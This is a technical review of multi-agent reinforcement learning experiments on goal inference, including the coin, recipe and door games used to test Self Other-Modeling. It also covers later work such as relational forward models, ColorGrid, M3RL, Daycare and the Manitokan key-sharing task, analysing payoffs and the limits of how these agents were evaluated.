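An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can still gain by guessing. One more orange coin raises the orange term from A² to (A + 1)², a gain of 2A + 1, so the first orange coin adds 1 point, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. One more red coin lowers the score by 2N + 1, so the first red coin loses the pair only 1 point, however many good coins they already have.

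Suppose the orange agent picks cyan or red by chance, with even odds, and takes one coin of that colour. Its average gain is

½(2B + 1) − ½(2N + 1) = B − N

This is zero at the start of the game and becomes positive once the pair has more cyan coins than red ones. The partner usually collects cyan, so a guess tends to become more attractive as the game goes on, even if the agent has learned nothing.

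Take a pair that has collected three orange coins, three cyan coins and no red ones, for a reward of 18, and let each agent take one more coin of a colour it chooses blindly. There are four equally likely results:

| Orange agent takes | Cyan agent takes | Final count (orange, cyan, red) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan | Orange | 4, 4, 0 | 32 |
| Cyan | Red | 3, 4, 1 | 24 |
| Red | Orange | 4, 3, 1 | 24 |
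| Red | Red | 3, 3, 2 | 14 |

Blind guessing earns the pair an average of 23.5 points, 5.5 more than stopping would. Two agents that knew each other's colours would take the right coins and get 32, which is 14 more than stopping. Guessing therefore gains about 39% of the possible improvement.

The even odds apply to an agent that first chooses a colour and then looks for a coin of that colour. An agent that grabs any coin not of its own colour does worse at this stage, because only one cyan coin is left, compared with four red ones. If both agents did this, choosing at random among the remaining coins, the average would be about 18.3, hardly better than stopping.

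The informed pair's 32 points also depend on the right coins being close enough. Suppose each agent can reach only one more coin, which is equally likely to be its partner's colour or red. An informed agent takes the coin unless it is red, so the pair averages 25 points. This is only 1.5 more than the blind pair, because a first red coin lowers the score only slightly. Information helps much more when an agent can choose between a good coin and a bad one.

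For these reasons, the total reward is an imprecise measure of inference. A pair that finishes with four orange coins, three cyan coins and no red ones scores 25 points. The agents may have worked out each other's colours early and divided the coins by distance, or each may have collected only its own colour on a board where those coins happened to lie close together. Averaging over many games removes the luck of the layout, but some agents still take more efficient routes than others, and a partner model can raise scores by making training smoother, as Petran and Edelkamp found with their heatmap agents.

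A more revealing measure compares the number of partner-colour coins an agent takes with the number of third-colour coins. An efficient route gives an agent more coins of every colour, but to take many more cyan coins than red ones, the orange agent has to tell the two colours apart. The own-colour rate is not enough to establish this, because if an orange agent's rate is 50%, the other half of its coins could be cyan or red.

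Even this comparison is slightly biased. The partner keeps removing cyan coins from the board, so an orange agent that picked up other coins at random would collect fewer cyan coins than red ones, and its gap would be a little below zero. An agent with a gap of exactly zero might therefore be doing slightly better than chance.

### What the agents collected in 2018

Raileanu and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times from different random starting points. SOM earned a higher average reward than the no-model agent and the two action predictors, but a lower one than the true-goal agent. The paper plots the results as curves and does not state final rewards or coin totals in the text, so the size of the differences between agents is unclear.

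The coin counts explain where the extra reward came from:

| Agent | Own colour compared with partner's colour | Partner's colour compared with third colour |
|---|---|---|
| True-goal agent | About equal | More of the partner's |
| SOM | More of its own | More of the partner's |
| No-model agent | More of its own | About equal |
| The two action predictors | More of their own | About equal |

The true-goal agent treated the two target colours alike, as it should if it knows both from the first move. SOM took clearly more partner-colour coins than third-colour ones, so it could tell the two colours apart in at least some games. It still favoured its own colour, which is partly sensible because that colour is the safe choice early in the game. SOM also made wrong guesses, which would strengthen this preference.

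The other three agents took as many coins of the penalised third colour as of their partner's colour. Agents that cannot tell these two colours apart may do well to pick up some of both, because an even-odds guess raises the reward on average as long as the pair has more coins of the partner's colour than of the third. This seems a better explanation than a failure to learn about the penalty.

The result for the two action predictors is the most informative. They predicted about half of their partner's actions correctly, compared with a fifth for uniform guessing among the five actions, but they were no better than the no-model agent at telling the partner's colour from the third colour.

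Many of an agent's moves can be predicted without knowing its colour. An agent in the left-hand column cannot usefully step left, and one crossing an empty part of the board will probably keep going. A move reveals the agent's colour when two coins lie in different directions, and there may be only a few such moves in ten turns. A network can reach a respectable average score by predicting the other moves well. A perfect score is impossible because the partner samples its actions at random from its policy's probabilities.

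Raileanu and colleagues concluded that an implicit model of the partner is a weak basis for choosing actions in some tasks. Their measurements support this for the agents they trained, but don't show whether a larger network, or one with more training, would have learned to recognise the partner's colour without a separate goal estimate.

### Stronger agents without a goal estimate

Later the same year, Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at DeepMind, obtained much better scores from agents that had no such estimate. In *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, they used the same board, the same twelve coins and ten steps per episode. Their ordinary agents received the board, one of the two good colours, and their own last action and reward, which is close to what the no-model agent received. But the recurrent part of their network had 256 units, compared with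 64 in the earlier coin-game agents, and the group trained four learners together, drawing the players for each game from them at random.

Tacchetti and colleagues report that these ordinary agents "vastly outperform" both the published SOM agents and the published agents with a separate action predictor. They offer two possible explanations, that the original baselines were poor and that the game is easier than it looks. They suspect that their ordinary agents were close to optimal.

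This weakens the case for SOM considerably. If a network with memory can learn from reward alone to use its partner's moves, then the game doesn't require explicit goal inference, and the agents that collected equal numbers of partner-colour and third-colour coins in the original experiment did so because of how they were built and trained. SOM still outperforms agents with the same small network, which may matter where computing power is limited.

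The comparison is not well controlled, though, because Tacchetti and colleagues compared their scores with the published curves, so the network, the learning algorithm and the training partners all differed. They also describe the reward only in words, as rising with good coins and falling with bad ones. If they didn't square the counts, the two sets of scores are on different scales. A fair test would give SOM and the no-model agent the larger network and train both the same way.

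The game might be easy because every board starts with four coins of each colour. If a cyan coin is missing and the orange agent didn't take it, its partner did. Late in a game, the agent could often identify its partner's colour by counting the remaining coins, without having followed its partner's moves. This works only after the partner has collected something, and a partner that guesses or takes coins in passing will sometimes mislead the agent. Still, counting coins is much simpler than working out which goal best explains a sequence of steps.

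### Predicting moves with a graph

The DeepMind work was mainly meant to test a new kind of action predictor, the relational forward model. It represents the board as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each coin and agent is a point labelled with its position and type, along with whether it is still available if it is a coin, or its last action if it is an agent. Links run from every coin to both agents and between the agents. For each link, the network computes a list of numbers describing how the item at one end affects the agent at the other. It combines these lists to predict each agent's next action. The network also has a memory, so a link can change during the game.

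To test the predictor on its own, Tacchetti and colleagues recorded 500,000 games between trained agents and used a further 2,500 for testing and analysis. They scored each model by how many steps it predicted before its first mistake about either agent. In the coin game, the relational forward model did better than a conventional recurrent network and a version of itself without links between different items. It also did substantially better than a similar model that had to estimate which items were linked. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that this estimation is unsuitable when a link's importance emerges only over time. In the coin game, an observer cannot know at the start which coins matter to which agent.

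They then built the predictor into a learning agent and paired it with partners that already played well. They added the predictor's forecast to the agent's view of the board. If the forecast gave the partner a 70% chance of moving down and a 30% chance of moving up, the square below the partner received the value 0.7 and the square above received 0.3. The agent gained no information that an ordinary agent lacked, because both could see the whole board, and the predictor learned at the same time as the policy.

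Agents with the predictor learned the game faster. To find out why, Tacchetti and colleagues counted coins in the same three groups as Raileanu and colleagues. The gap between partner-colour coins and third-colour coins was significantly wider for the agent with the predictor, for example after about 50 million steps of training. So the agent had learned to tell the two colours apart sooner, and its advantage did not come only from moving around the board more efficiently.

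This conflicts with the earlier result, in which action predictors didn't help agents distinguish the colours. The graph may explain the difference, since it connects each agent to each coin and so makes it easier to represent that an agent is heading for one coin and ignoring another. The partners may also explain it, since a partner that already plays well makes informative moves from the start of training, while two beginners training together can learn little from each other at first. Both the graph and the partners changed between the experiments, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

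### When guessing is profitable, agents may never learn to infer

*ColorGrid* (2025) discusses the hidden-colour game, which it calls Coingrid, and presents a larger, related game in which the goal can change during play. The "Coin Game" in *JaxMARL* (2023), a collection of multi-agent environments and algorithms, is instead the dilemma version.

In ColorGrid, a leader and a follower move around a 32-by-32 board containing blocks of three colours. Collecting a block of the goal colour earns both agents points, and collecting a block of either other colour loses them points. Only the leader knows the goal colour, so the follower has to infer it from where the leader goes. At each step, the goal has about a 2% chance of switching to another colour. Whenever an agent collects a block, a new one of the same colour appears, so the follower cannot identify the goal by counting the blocks that are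 left.

One of the experiments bears directly on the value of guessing. The leader was a trained agent that no longer changed its policy, and the follower learned from scratch with a standard reinforcement learning method. Across three versions of the game, a wrong block always cost 1 point, but the reward for a right one varied. This changed the average value of a block chosen at random:

| Points for a right block | Average value of a random block | What the follower learned |
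|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.67 | To collect every block, whatever its colour |
| 2 | 0 | To collect the goal colour often, with some mistakes |
| 1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

The follower learned to use the leader's behaviour only when blind guessing earned zero reward on average. When the reward was large, it earned enough by taking every block and never found the better strategy. When the reward was small, it learned to avoid blocks before it could discover that the leader's choices showed which ones were good. These results come from a single random starting point, so the exact behaviour could vary between runs.

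By the B − N formula, an even-odds guess in the hidden-colour coin game is worth nothing at the start, as in the middle row of the table, but has a positive value once the partner has collected some of its own colour. Agents therefore have less incentive to infer the partner's colour than the penalty seems to create, which may partly explain why the weaker agents of 2018 settled on taking both kinds of coin. The comparison with ColorGrid is loose because ColorGrid has a much larger board and a goal that moves.

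A harsher penalty may not help. Even when both ColorGrid agents knew the goal colour, training with the full penalty from the start taught them to avoid blocks, and their combined score was −0.7 over 128 steps. When the penalty began at zero and rose gradually early in training, the score was 48.8. Both figures are for agents that also practised predicting the goal colour. Without that practice, the scores were −1.0 and 32.8. A follower that had to infer the goal explored while mistakes carried no penalty, but stopped collecting blocks once the penalty began to rise. Followers that had first trained with full knowledge of the goal did better than those that started from scratch.

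For comparison, *ColorGrid* includes a hand-written follower that heads for the nearest block of the colour the leader last picked up. This follower is not trained and uses no probabilities or model of the leader. In the experiment with three reward levels, it clearly outscored every trained follower, including the one that had learned to prefer the goal colour.

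## The recipe game: competing for the same ingredients

In the recipe game, an agent that infers the other agent's goal can use that knowledge to beat it. Raileanu and colleagues built the game to test SOM, their method in which an agent uses its own policy to infer another's goal, on agents that cannot both succeed. Each agent has a secret recipe of three items to collect, and the two recipes always share an item.

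### The rules

The board has four rows and six columns and holds two suns, two stars, two moons and two lightning bolts. There are four recipes:

- **Sun recipe:** sun, sun, star
- **Star recipe:** star, star, moon
- **Moon recipe:** moon, moon, lightning
- **Lightning recipe:** lightning, lightning, sun

An agent receives the name of its recipe but not the list of ingredients, so it has to learn from the rewards which items the recipe needs. It can move in four directions, pass, or pick up the item on its square. Unlike in the coin game, walking over an item doesn't collect it. The game ends after 50 steps. An agent gets 1 point for completing its recipe and loses 0.1 for each item it picked up but didn't need.

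The agents start at opposite ends of the same row. One item of each type lies in the second or third column, and the other four items lie in the mirror-image squares of the fourth and fifth columns. Each agent therefore has one item of each type on its own side, as far from it as the matching item is from its rival. A randomly chosen agent moves first.

Every recipe uses both copies of one item and one copy of another. The sun recipe shares stars with the star recipe and suns with the lightning recipe, but shares nothing with the moon recipe. In each episode, one agent gets a random recipe and the other gets one that overlaps with it. Together they need three copies of an item, but the board has only two, so at most one agent can finish. Raileanu and colleagues don't say whether both agents could draw the same recipe. If they could, each would need both copies of the same item, and two quick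 agents would probably take one each and both fail.

### One pairing, move by move

On one possible board, the sun agent, on the left, needs two suns and a star, and the star agent, on the right, needs two stars and a moon.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | sun | moon | moon | sun | |
| **Row 2** | sun agent | | | | | star agent |
| **Row 3** | | | star | star | | |
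| **Row 4** | | lightning | | | lightning | |

With no rival, the sun agent's shortest route is to collect both suns and then a star, which takes 11 actions, counting each pick-up as one. But the star agent can have both stars by its sixth action and a moon by its ninth. The sun agent gets its second sun on its seventh action, when no stars are left.

If the sun agent goes for a star first, its recipe takes 12 actions, one more than before, but it has the star by its fourth action. The star agent cannot reach that star before its fifth action, even if it ignores the one on its own side. Missing a single star ruins the star agent's recipe, and the sun agent can then collect the suns without hurrying.

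| Sun agent's order | Sun agent reaches a star | Star agent has both stars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suns first | Too late | On its 6th action | Star agent finishes on its 9th action |
| Star first | On its 4th action | Never | Sun agent finishes on its 12th action |

Against a rival with the lightning recipe, the same sun agent should collect the suns first, because it needs both and that rival needs one of them. The sun agent needs two suns and a star whichever recipe the rival has, so knowing the rival's recipe only helps it decide what to collect first. In the hidden-colour coin game, by contrast, learning the partner's colour changes which coins are worth collecting.

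Inference is harder to detect from what the agents collect in the recipe game, because an agent that knows its rival's recipe can end up with the same three items as one that doesn't. The two would differ in the order in which they collect the items, which Raileanu and colleagues did not report.

The pairing also favors an agent that needs only one copy of the shared item, even though the board is mirrored. That agent is always at least one step closer than its rival to the copy on its own side, so it can always secure that copy by going straight for it, as long as the agents cannot block each other's way. The star agent can win only if the sun agent delays, takes the suns first or misjudges its rival. The random draw evens this out over many episodes, since each agent sometimes needs one copy and sometimes both.

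### Rivals without a zero-sum payoff

Raileanu and colleagues describe the recipe game as adversarial, and the agents do compete for items that only one of them can use. But the payoffs are not zero-sum, because one agent's gain is not automatically the other's loss. The table compares these payoffs with those of a zero-sum version. It lists the sun agent's payoff first and leaves out the penalties for useless items.

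| Result | Recipe game | Zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|
| Sun agent finishes | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Star agent finishes | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Neither finishes | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the recipe game, the two agents' payoffs add up to 1 if either agent finishes and to 0 if neither does. Neither agent earns anything from the other's failure.

The difference affects what a losing agent should do. On the board above, suppose the sun agent has taken its star and the star agent can no longer finish. The star agent could still stop the sun agent from finishing by taking the right-hand sun, which it can reach by its eighth action, well before the sun agent gets there on its twelfth. But it would lose 0.1 points and gain nothing, so it should leave the sun alone. In the zero-sum version, it should take the sun, because losing 0.1 points is better than losing a whole point when its rival finishes. An agent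 trained on the actual rewards therefore has a reason to take shared items early, but not to take them just to block its rival.

Raileanu and colleagues wrote "adversarial settings" in the preprint's abstract and changed it to "competitive settings" in the version published at the ICML conference. "Competitive" is the better description. The game isn't a social dilemma either, because at most one agent can finish its recipe however they both behave, so there is no cooperative outcome that selfishness could spoil.

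Competition gives an agent a reason to hide its goal. A partner in the coin game benefits when its moves are easy to read, but the star agent does better if its rival doesn't infer that it is after stars until it has collected both. The rival, in turn, benefits from making the star agent reveal its goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that does something similar with people, steering a game towards situations where the person's next choice reveals the most about their goal. SOM has no component for concealing a goal or drawing one out, although its policy could in principle learn to do either if that won more games. On a board this small, an agent might lose more than it gained by taking a detour to mislead its rival.

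### How the agents trained and who won

Before the agents competed, Raileanu and colleagues trained the comparison agents on an easier version in which the two recipes shared no items. With the four recipes above, that means pairing suns with moons or stars with lightning. All the agents learned to complete their recipes about 90% of the time. In this stage they learned what the recipe names meant and how to collect the items, but they had no reason to pay attention to each other.

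SOM then started from the network of the pretrained no-model agent. It therefore already headed for the right items and avoided the slow start it has in the coin game. It still had to learn how to use an estimate of the rival's recipe, because the no-model agent had never had one.

Different kinds of agent then played each other with overlapping recipes. They began learning only after the first 100,000 episodes. SOM adjusted its goal estimate five times per observed move, half as often as in most of the other experiments.

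| Match-up | Result |
|---|---|
| SOM against the no-model agent or either action predictor | SOM won about 75–80%, its rival about 15–20% |
| Separate action predictor against the no-model agent | A tie |
| True-goal agent against SOM | The true-goal agent won by a large margin |
| Two agents of the same kind | Each won about 40–50% |

The win rates in a row may not add up to 100%, because both agents can fail. Up to a tenth of SOM's games against the weaker agents ended without a winner, as did up to a fifth of the games between agents of the same kind. The even scores between agents of the same kind don't show how skilled they are, since two equally bad agents would also win equally often.

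SOM won more often than the uneven pairings alone would explain. If the agents never had identical recipes and the draw was even, SOM needed only one copy of the shared item in half of its games. Winning all of those and no others would have given it 50%, so to reach 75–80% it must also have won at least half of the games in which it needed both copies. Its rivals could have prevented this by going straight for the shared item, so they must often have gone for it too late, as one would expect from agents that don't know which of their items is in danger.

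The tie between the separate action predictor and the no-model agent is more surprising, because the predictor's design came from competitive games. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) tested the original on simulated soccer and a trivia game, where it did better than a standard method without an opponent model. In the recipe game, the adapted version gained no advantage from predicting the rival's next move, possibly because the sun agent has to decide at the outset whether to go for a star, long before its rival's next step could show that the star is about to disappear.

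### What a win rate can show

Small differences in speed matter more in the recipe game than in the coin game. If the sun agent wastes two moves on its way to the star, its rival can take both stars and the sun agent loses the whole point. In the coin game, an agent that wastes two moves might miss one coin out of several. An agent that is only slightly faster could therefore win most recipe games without knowing anything about its rival.

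Pretraining gave SOM and the no-model agent the same starting network and the same ability to collect items, so SOM didn't win because of a head start. But both kept learning while they competed, and SOM does far more computation per episode. Given the same computing time, the no-model agent could have played more episodes and perhaps learned a faster route or a better habit, such as heading for whichever of its items the rival seemed to be approaching.

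The true-goal agent's large margin over SOM suggests that knowing the other agent's goal helps a great deal. It also means that SOM's estimates were often wrong or late. When SOM did identify the recipe, it usually did so within the first five steps. On the board above, the sun agent picks up its star at step seven or eight, so an estimate at step five could be too late if the agent had already set off towards the suns.

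Winning is weak evidence that a player's model of its rival is correct. Goodman and Lucas tested this in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020), using a simple war game in which two armies fight over a map of connected points. The opponent was a fixed program that attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders ten to one. They gave their players 100 different models of this opponent, some nearly right and some badly wrong about when it would attack or retreat, and ran 2,000 games with each.

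The players used two planning methods. One, Monte Carlo tree search, explores a branching tree of possible moves and searches the promising branches more. It generally did better with a model of the opponent, even an inaccurate one. The other method makes random changes to a single plan and keeps the ones that help. An inaccurate model made it play worse. Goodman and Lucas also cite work on the card game Spades in which a wrong model sometimes helped, because it led the player to make moves its opponent did not expect.

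A better test would keep the player the same and change only what it knows. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, did this with language models that write game-playing programs. A model first watched a hidden program play and tried to reconstruct its code. Then five models of varying ability each wrote programs to beat the hidden one, revising them over five rounds, under three conditions:

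- **Blind:** the model had only the rules of the game.
- **Recovered:** it also had the reconstructed code.
- **Oracle:** it had the opponent's real code.

These conditions correspond to the no-model agent, SOM and the true-goal agent, except that the same five models played in all three. Averaged over four games, every model won least often when blind, more often with the recovered code and most often with the real code. Even an imperfect reconstruction helped, but Rahmani and colleagues had picked the opponents whose code they had recovered best, and those opponents never adapted.

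The two strongest models had a large advantage over their blind versions in the first round, but it shrank towards zero as the blind versions learned from the results of earlier rounds, while weaker models kept their advantage. Rahmani and colleagues also found that models gained most against the opponents they did worst against when blind. That correlation is partly automatic, because an unluckily low blind score makes the gain look larger. The change over the rounds is better evidence, and it suggests that a stronger no-model agent might have closed some of the gap to SOM in the recipe game, as better-trained ordinary agents did in the coin game.

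SOM's estimate of the rival's recipe is a separate input, so a researcher could easily test how much it helps by giving one trained agent the true recipe, its own estimate or a random recipe, and comparing how often it wins with each. Petran and Edelkamp ran a similar check by blanking out their agents' forecasts of where a rival was heading. Raileanu and colleagues instead compared separately trained agents, so their win rates reflect both the value of knowing the rival's recipe and any other differences in how well the agents had learned to play.

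## The door game and other tasks with unequal roles

The door game is the third task that Raileanu and colleagues built to test SOM. Unlike in the coin and recipe games, where both agents have the same job, one agent has to stand on a switch while the other walks through a door, and neither is told which role to take.

### The rules

The board has five rows and nine columns. Five goal squares lie along the left wall, each behind its own door, and five switches lie along the right wall. A door is open only while an agent stands on the matching switch. Each agent gets a secret number from one to five that identifies its goal. The agents start on random squares and can move in four directions or pass. Each loses 0.1 points for every step it takes. The game ends when either agent reaches its own goal, which earns both agents 3 points, or after 22 steps.

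If the pair succeeds on each agent's eighth move, both get 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 points. In a failed game, each agent loses 2.2 points if it makes 22 moves. But the agents take turns, and the 20 steps of the coin game meant ten moves each. If the 22 steps here are also a joint total, each agent makes 11 moves and loses 1.1 points when the pair fails.

The pair has to settle who walks and who holds the switch, and the holder has to work out which door the walker wants. The walker needs to know only its own goal, and the holder's goal doesn't matter in that game. If both agents picked roles at random, they would end up in different roles half the time. A holder that then picked a switch at random and stayed there would be right one time in five, so the pair would succeed in one game in ten. Even with the roles settled, choosing a switch at random loses points on average. If success comes on the eighth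 move, each agent's expected payoff is −1.32 when the penalty for failure is 2.2, and −0.44 when it is 1.1.

### What the walker's route reveals

A walker that waits in front of its door makes its goal obvious, but by then the holder has lost time. The walker can reveal its goal earlier through its choice of route. Suppose it starts in the second row, near the right wall, and its door is in the fourth row. If it goes left first, its early moves fit all five doors equally well. If it goes down two squares and then turns left, the holder can guess the door after three moves. Both routes are the same length, and because the reward is shared, the walker has a reason to take the clearer one.

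The holder can also prepare by waiting on the middle switch. The board has five rows and five switches on its right wall, so the switches must be next to one another, and the middle one is at most two moves from any other.

With this layout, the pair can also succeed without inferring anything about doors. The walker can wait at its door while the holder tries each switch in turn. If the holder starts at one end and spends two moves on each switch, it will try two wrong ones on average, which lowers each agent's score by about 0.4 points. The 22 moves each agent gets are usually enough for this, though 11 often wouldn't be. Raileanu and colleagues report the share of games won, so a pair that searched the switches in time would score as well as one that inferred the goal. They don't say whether any agents did this.

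### Learning both roles

Raileanu and colleagues drew the two players for each game from a pool of five agents, each with its own policy, and gave no sign of which two were playing. Otherwise an agent could have specialised in one role and recognised partners that specialised in the other. Without labels, fixed specialists do badly because at most six of the ten possible pairs have one of each, which happens when two of the five always walk and three always hold, or the reverse. Softmax's *Firm*, a factory game for AI policies in which one manager sees the orders and four workers see the machines, similarly assigns roles at random so that no policy can choose to be the manager.

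Agents in the door game can still choose their roles without inferring much about each other. Both see the whole board, so all five could learn that whoever starts closer to the doors walks. This rule fails only when both agents are equally close.

SOM needs agents that have learned both roles, because it interprets a partner's moves by running the agent's own policy from the partner's position. An agent that had only held switches would learn to head for the right wall whatever its goal. If its partner walked left, its policy would give that move a low probability under all five goals, so the agent couldn't tell from the move which door the partner wanted. An agent that has also practised walking has learned to go to different doors for different goals, so it can infer the partner's goal by comparing how probable the partner's moves are under each one.

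Raileanu and colleagues found that their agents learned to play both roles. SOM's lead over the two action predictors was smaller than in the coin and recipe games, and SOM needed more steps to identify the partner's goal. The researchers suggest that this delay partly explains the smaller lead, since a holder that learns the right door near the end has little time to reach the switch. Results also varied more during training because different agents learned to infer and use goals at different stages.

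Some of the delay may be harmless. A good holder goes to the switch its partner needs, so its moves reveal almost nothing about its own goal. A walker may therefore never identify that goal, but this doesn't hurt its play. An accuracy figure that counts walkers as well as holders would understate how well SOM does the inference the game requires.

### Other ways to divide the work

Other tasks give agents different abilities or knowledge and change who has to infer what. In *M3RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained a manager to hire workers whose preferences it couldn't see. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of multi-agent games, includes Daycare, which has a parent and a child. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) studied agents that help each other without being seen to do so.

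| Task | Who has to infer | What they have to infer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door game | The agent on the switch | The partner's role and door | The partner's route |
| M3RL | The manager | Each worker's preferences, skills and current aim | The worker's moves and its record on past contracts |
| Daycare | The parent | Which fruit the child can eat | The fruit the child tries to pick |
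| Daycare | The child | Which plants it can reach, and whether the parent will help | Its own failed attempts and the parent's response |
| Hidden gifts | Both agents | Whether giving up a key pays | A shared reward that comes later |

### A manager that offers contracts

M3RL stands for Mind-aware Multi-agent Management Reinforcement Learning. In its simpler test, four workers move around a grid that holds ten resources of four types. Each worker prefers one type but may not be able to dig it up. The manager offers each worker a contract that names a type of resource and a bonus of 1 or 2 points, but it can't give orders. For every resource a worker collects under contract, the manager earns 3 points minus the bonus.

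A worker values its preferred type at 1 and the others at 0, adds any bonus on offer, and goes for the type with the highest total:

| Contract | Value of the contract to the worker | Value of its best alternative | Manager's gain if it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred type, bonus 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other type, bonus 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other type, bonus 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A manager that knows a worker's preference can therefore avoid paying 2 when the worker would accept 1. It also needs to know the worker's skills, because workers accept contracts for things they can't collect. The manager pays only for results, so it loses no points on these contracts, but they waste the worker's time.

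Shu and Tian gave the manager a running estimate of how often each worker finishes each kind of contract within a given time. After a contract ends, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the worker succeeded. A second component reads the worker's moves during the current episode and learns to predict the next move. To explore, the manager gives a worker a random goal with probability 0.1 and keeps that goal for the whole episode. If it kept changing the goal, it would never find out whether the worker could have finished.

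In all the tests, the trained manager earned about as much as a manager that was told each worker's true preferences and skills. The informed manager serves the same purpose here as the true-goal agent in the coin game. In the hardest version of the resource game, each worker had a new preference every episode, so the manager couldn't learn it from the record of past contracts. When Shu and Tian added walls that weren't there in training, rewards fell most in this version, because the manager had to infer intentions from the workers' paths, which the walls made more complicated.

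Predicting the workers' moves mattered most in a crafting task, where eight workers had to gather materials and make intermediate items before the manager earned anything. Without the prediction task or a separate forecast of future achievements and payments, the network had almost nothing to learn from.

The manager also adapted quickly when Shu and Tian replaced 75% of the team every 2,000 episodes, while a manager that used ordinary exploration never earned a comparable reward. Most of the workers followed fixed rules, though, and those that had learned their policies had done so without interacting with this manager. A worker that could learn from its contracts might pretend to dislike a job to get a larger bonus, and M3RL doesn't test whether the manager would detect this.

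### A parent and a child

In Daycare, both players lack information that the other has. Red and yellow fruit grow on trees and shrubs, and the players differ in what they can do and see:

| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Can pick from | Trees and shrubs | Shrubs only |
| Can eat | Both kinds of fruit | One kind |
| Cannot tell apart | The two kinds of fruit | Trees and shrubs |

If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward from eating. Both players can see how long it has been since the child last ate. They cannot talk, so the child has to show what it wants by trying to pick it.

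All fruit looks the same to the parent, so even a parent that understands this signal can't learn that the child likes, say, yellow fruit and then go and find more. The child has to point out each piece, or the two have to rely on places where the right fruit tends to grow. The page for meltingpot-pz's *Daycare*, an unofficial version of the game, mentions such location conventions as a common way to succeed.

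In that version, the child learns about plants from its failures. Its attempts to pick from a shrub succeed with a probability of 0.3, and its attempts to pick from a tree always fail. If it starts out thinking that a plant is equally likely to be either, it should put the probability of a tree at 0.86 after five failures. Giving up at that point would save it time if it were alone, but with a helpful parent nearby it should keep trying, because its attempts show the parent what to pick.

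Agapiou and colleagues compare Daycare to an assistance game, in which a helper shares another player's reward but doesn't know what that reward depends on. In Daycare, the parent's and child's rewards are linked but not equal. Suppose a child eats only when its parent feeds it. A parent that ignores the child can still earn rewards in 200 of every 300 steps. A parent that feeds the child every 200 steps avoids all tantrums. If that parent eats at a steady rate the rest of the time, it earns more than one that ignores the child, as long as each feeding takes fewer than about 67 steps. Softmax's *Daycare*, a version that runs as an online league, removes this trade-off by rewarding the parent only when the child eats.

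*Melting Pot 2.0* tests a trained agent with a partner it hasn't met. A trained child may meet a parent that follows it and picks whatever the child reaches for, or one that ignores it, so the child should stick to shrubs. A trained parent may meet a child that keeps reaching for the fruit it wants, or an independent one that soon moves on and needs help only when close to a tantrum. An agent that behaves the same way with every partner would do badly in at least one test for its role, so the tests measure whether it can tell what kind of partner it has.

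A good score in Daycare itself is less informative. In *CoDreamer* (2024), agents that learned a simulator of their environment clearly outperformed a standard method on a set of four Melting Pot tasks, including Daycare. But every player received the sum of all players' rewards, so the parent didn't have to learn that the child's welfare affected its own. The evaluation also left out the tests with unfamiliar partners.

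### Help that nobody sees

Inference becomes harder when the partner is often out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests this in a cooking game where each agent sees only a five-by-five area around itself. Its method, PIP, predicts the partner's intention despite the limited view and outscored the methods it was compared with. Malenfant and Richards went further with a task in which an agent can't tell whether its partner has helped at all.

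The Manitokan task is named after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use. Two agents share a four-by-four grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. It can move forward, turn, pick up the key, drop it, or open its own door if it has the key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its door. When both doors are open, each agent gets 1 more point and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 150 steps.

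The first agent to find the key should open its door and then drop the key for its partner. If the partner uses it, both finish with 1.5 points. If the first agent keeps the key, it gets 0.5 and its partner gets nothing. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. The shared reward arrives long after the drop, and only if the partner has already learned to find the key and use it. The partner also can't tell whether the key it finds was dropped or was there from the start. The game isn't a social dilemma, because the first agent loses nothing by dropping the key, and neither agent has a secret preference for the other to discover.

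Malenfant and Richards tried nine learning methods, several of them designed for teams. With all nine, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Random agents sometimes drop the key by accident, whereas the trained ones learned to hold on to it or, with some methods, to avoid it. A single agent with one door and one key could learn the task, so the basic sequence of actions wasn't the problem. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key didn't help.

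Telling each agent its own last action did help. Its network had a memory, so it could now connect a drop with a later reward. With this addition, agents trained with the simplest method, an ordinary policy gradient, opened both doors far more often than random agents did. A policy gradient method makes actions more likely when they lead to higher returns. Agents trained with three more elaborate methods still failed. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the limits some other methods place on each update get in the way here, but they haven't established the cause. The order of actions also mattered, since agents that received their last eight actions in a shuffled order almost never succeeded.

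Success still fluctuated a lot, so Malenfant and Richards proposed adding a term to the learning rule. The term adjusts the part of the update that comes from the shared reward, because the value of dropping the key depends on the partner's policy, which changes as the partner learns. The first version of the term used the partner's policy. Since the best policy is the same for both agents, they then replaced it with the agent's own. This "self-correction" needs no access to the partner, and it gave the steadiest results of the variants they compared. LOLA, an older method that accounts for how a partner learns, reached a similar median success rate but was less stable.

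Self-correction requires the agent to know in advance which part of its reward is individual and which is shared. The derivation also assumes that the pair has already succeeded in the episode, so the self-correction term makes cooperation more reliable once it occurs but doesn't explain how agents first find it. In the tests, agents still needed to know their last action.

Small changes to the rewards had large effects. Agents learned faster when they got an extra point for dropping the key after opening the door, but a penalty for keeping it made them avoid the key altogether. They never learned to share when they got only the individual reward, and they succeeded much less often with only the shared one.

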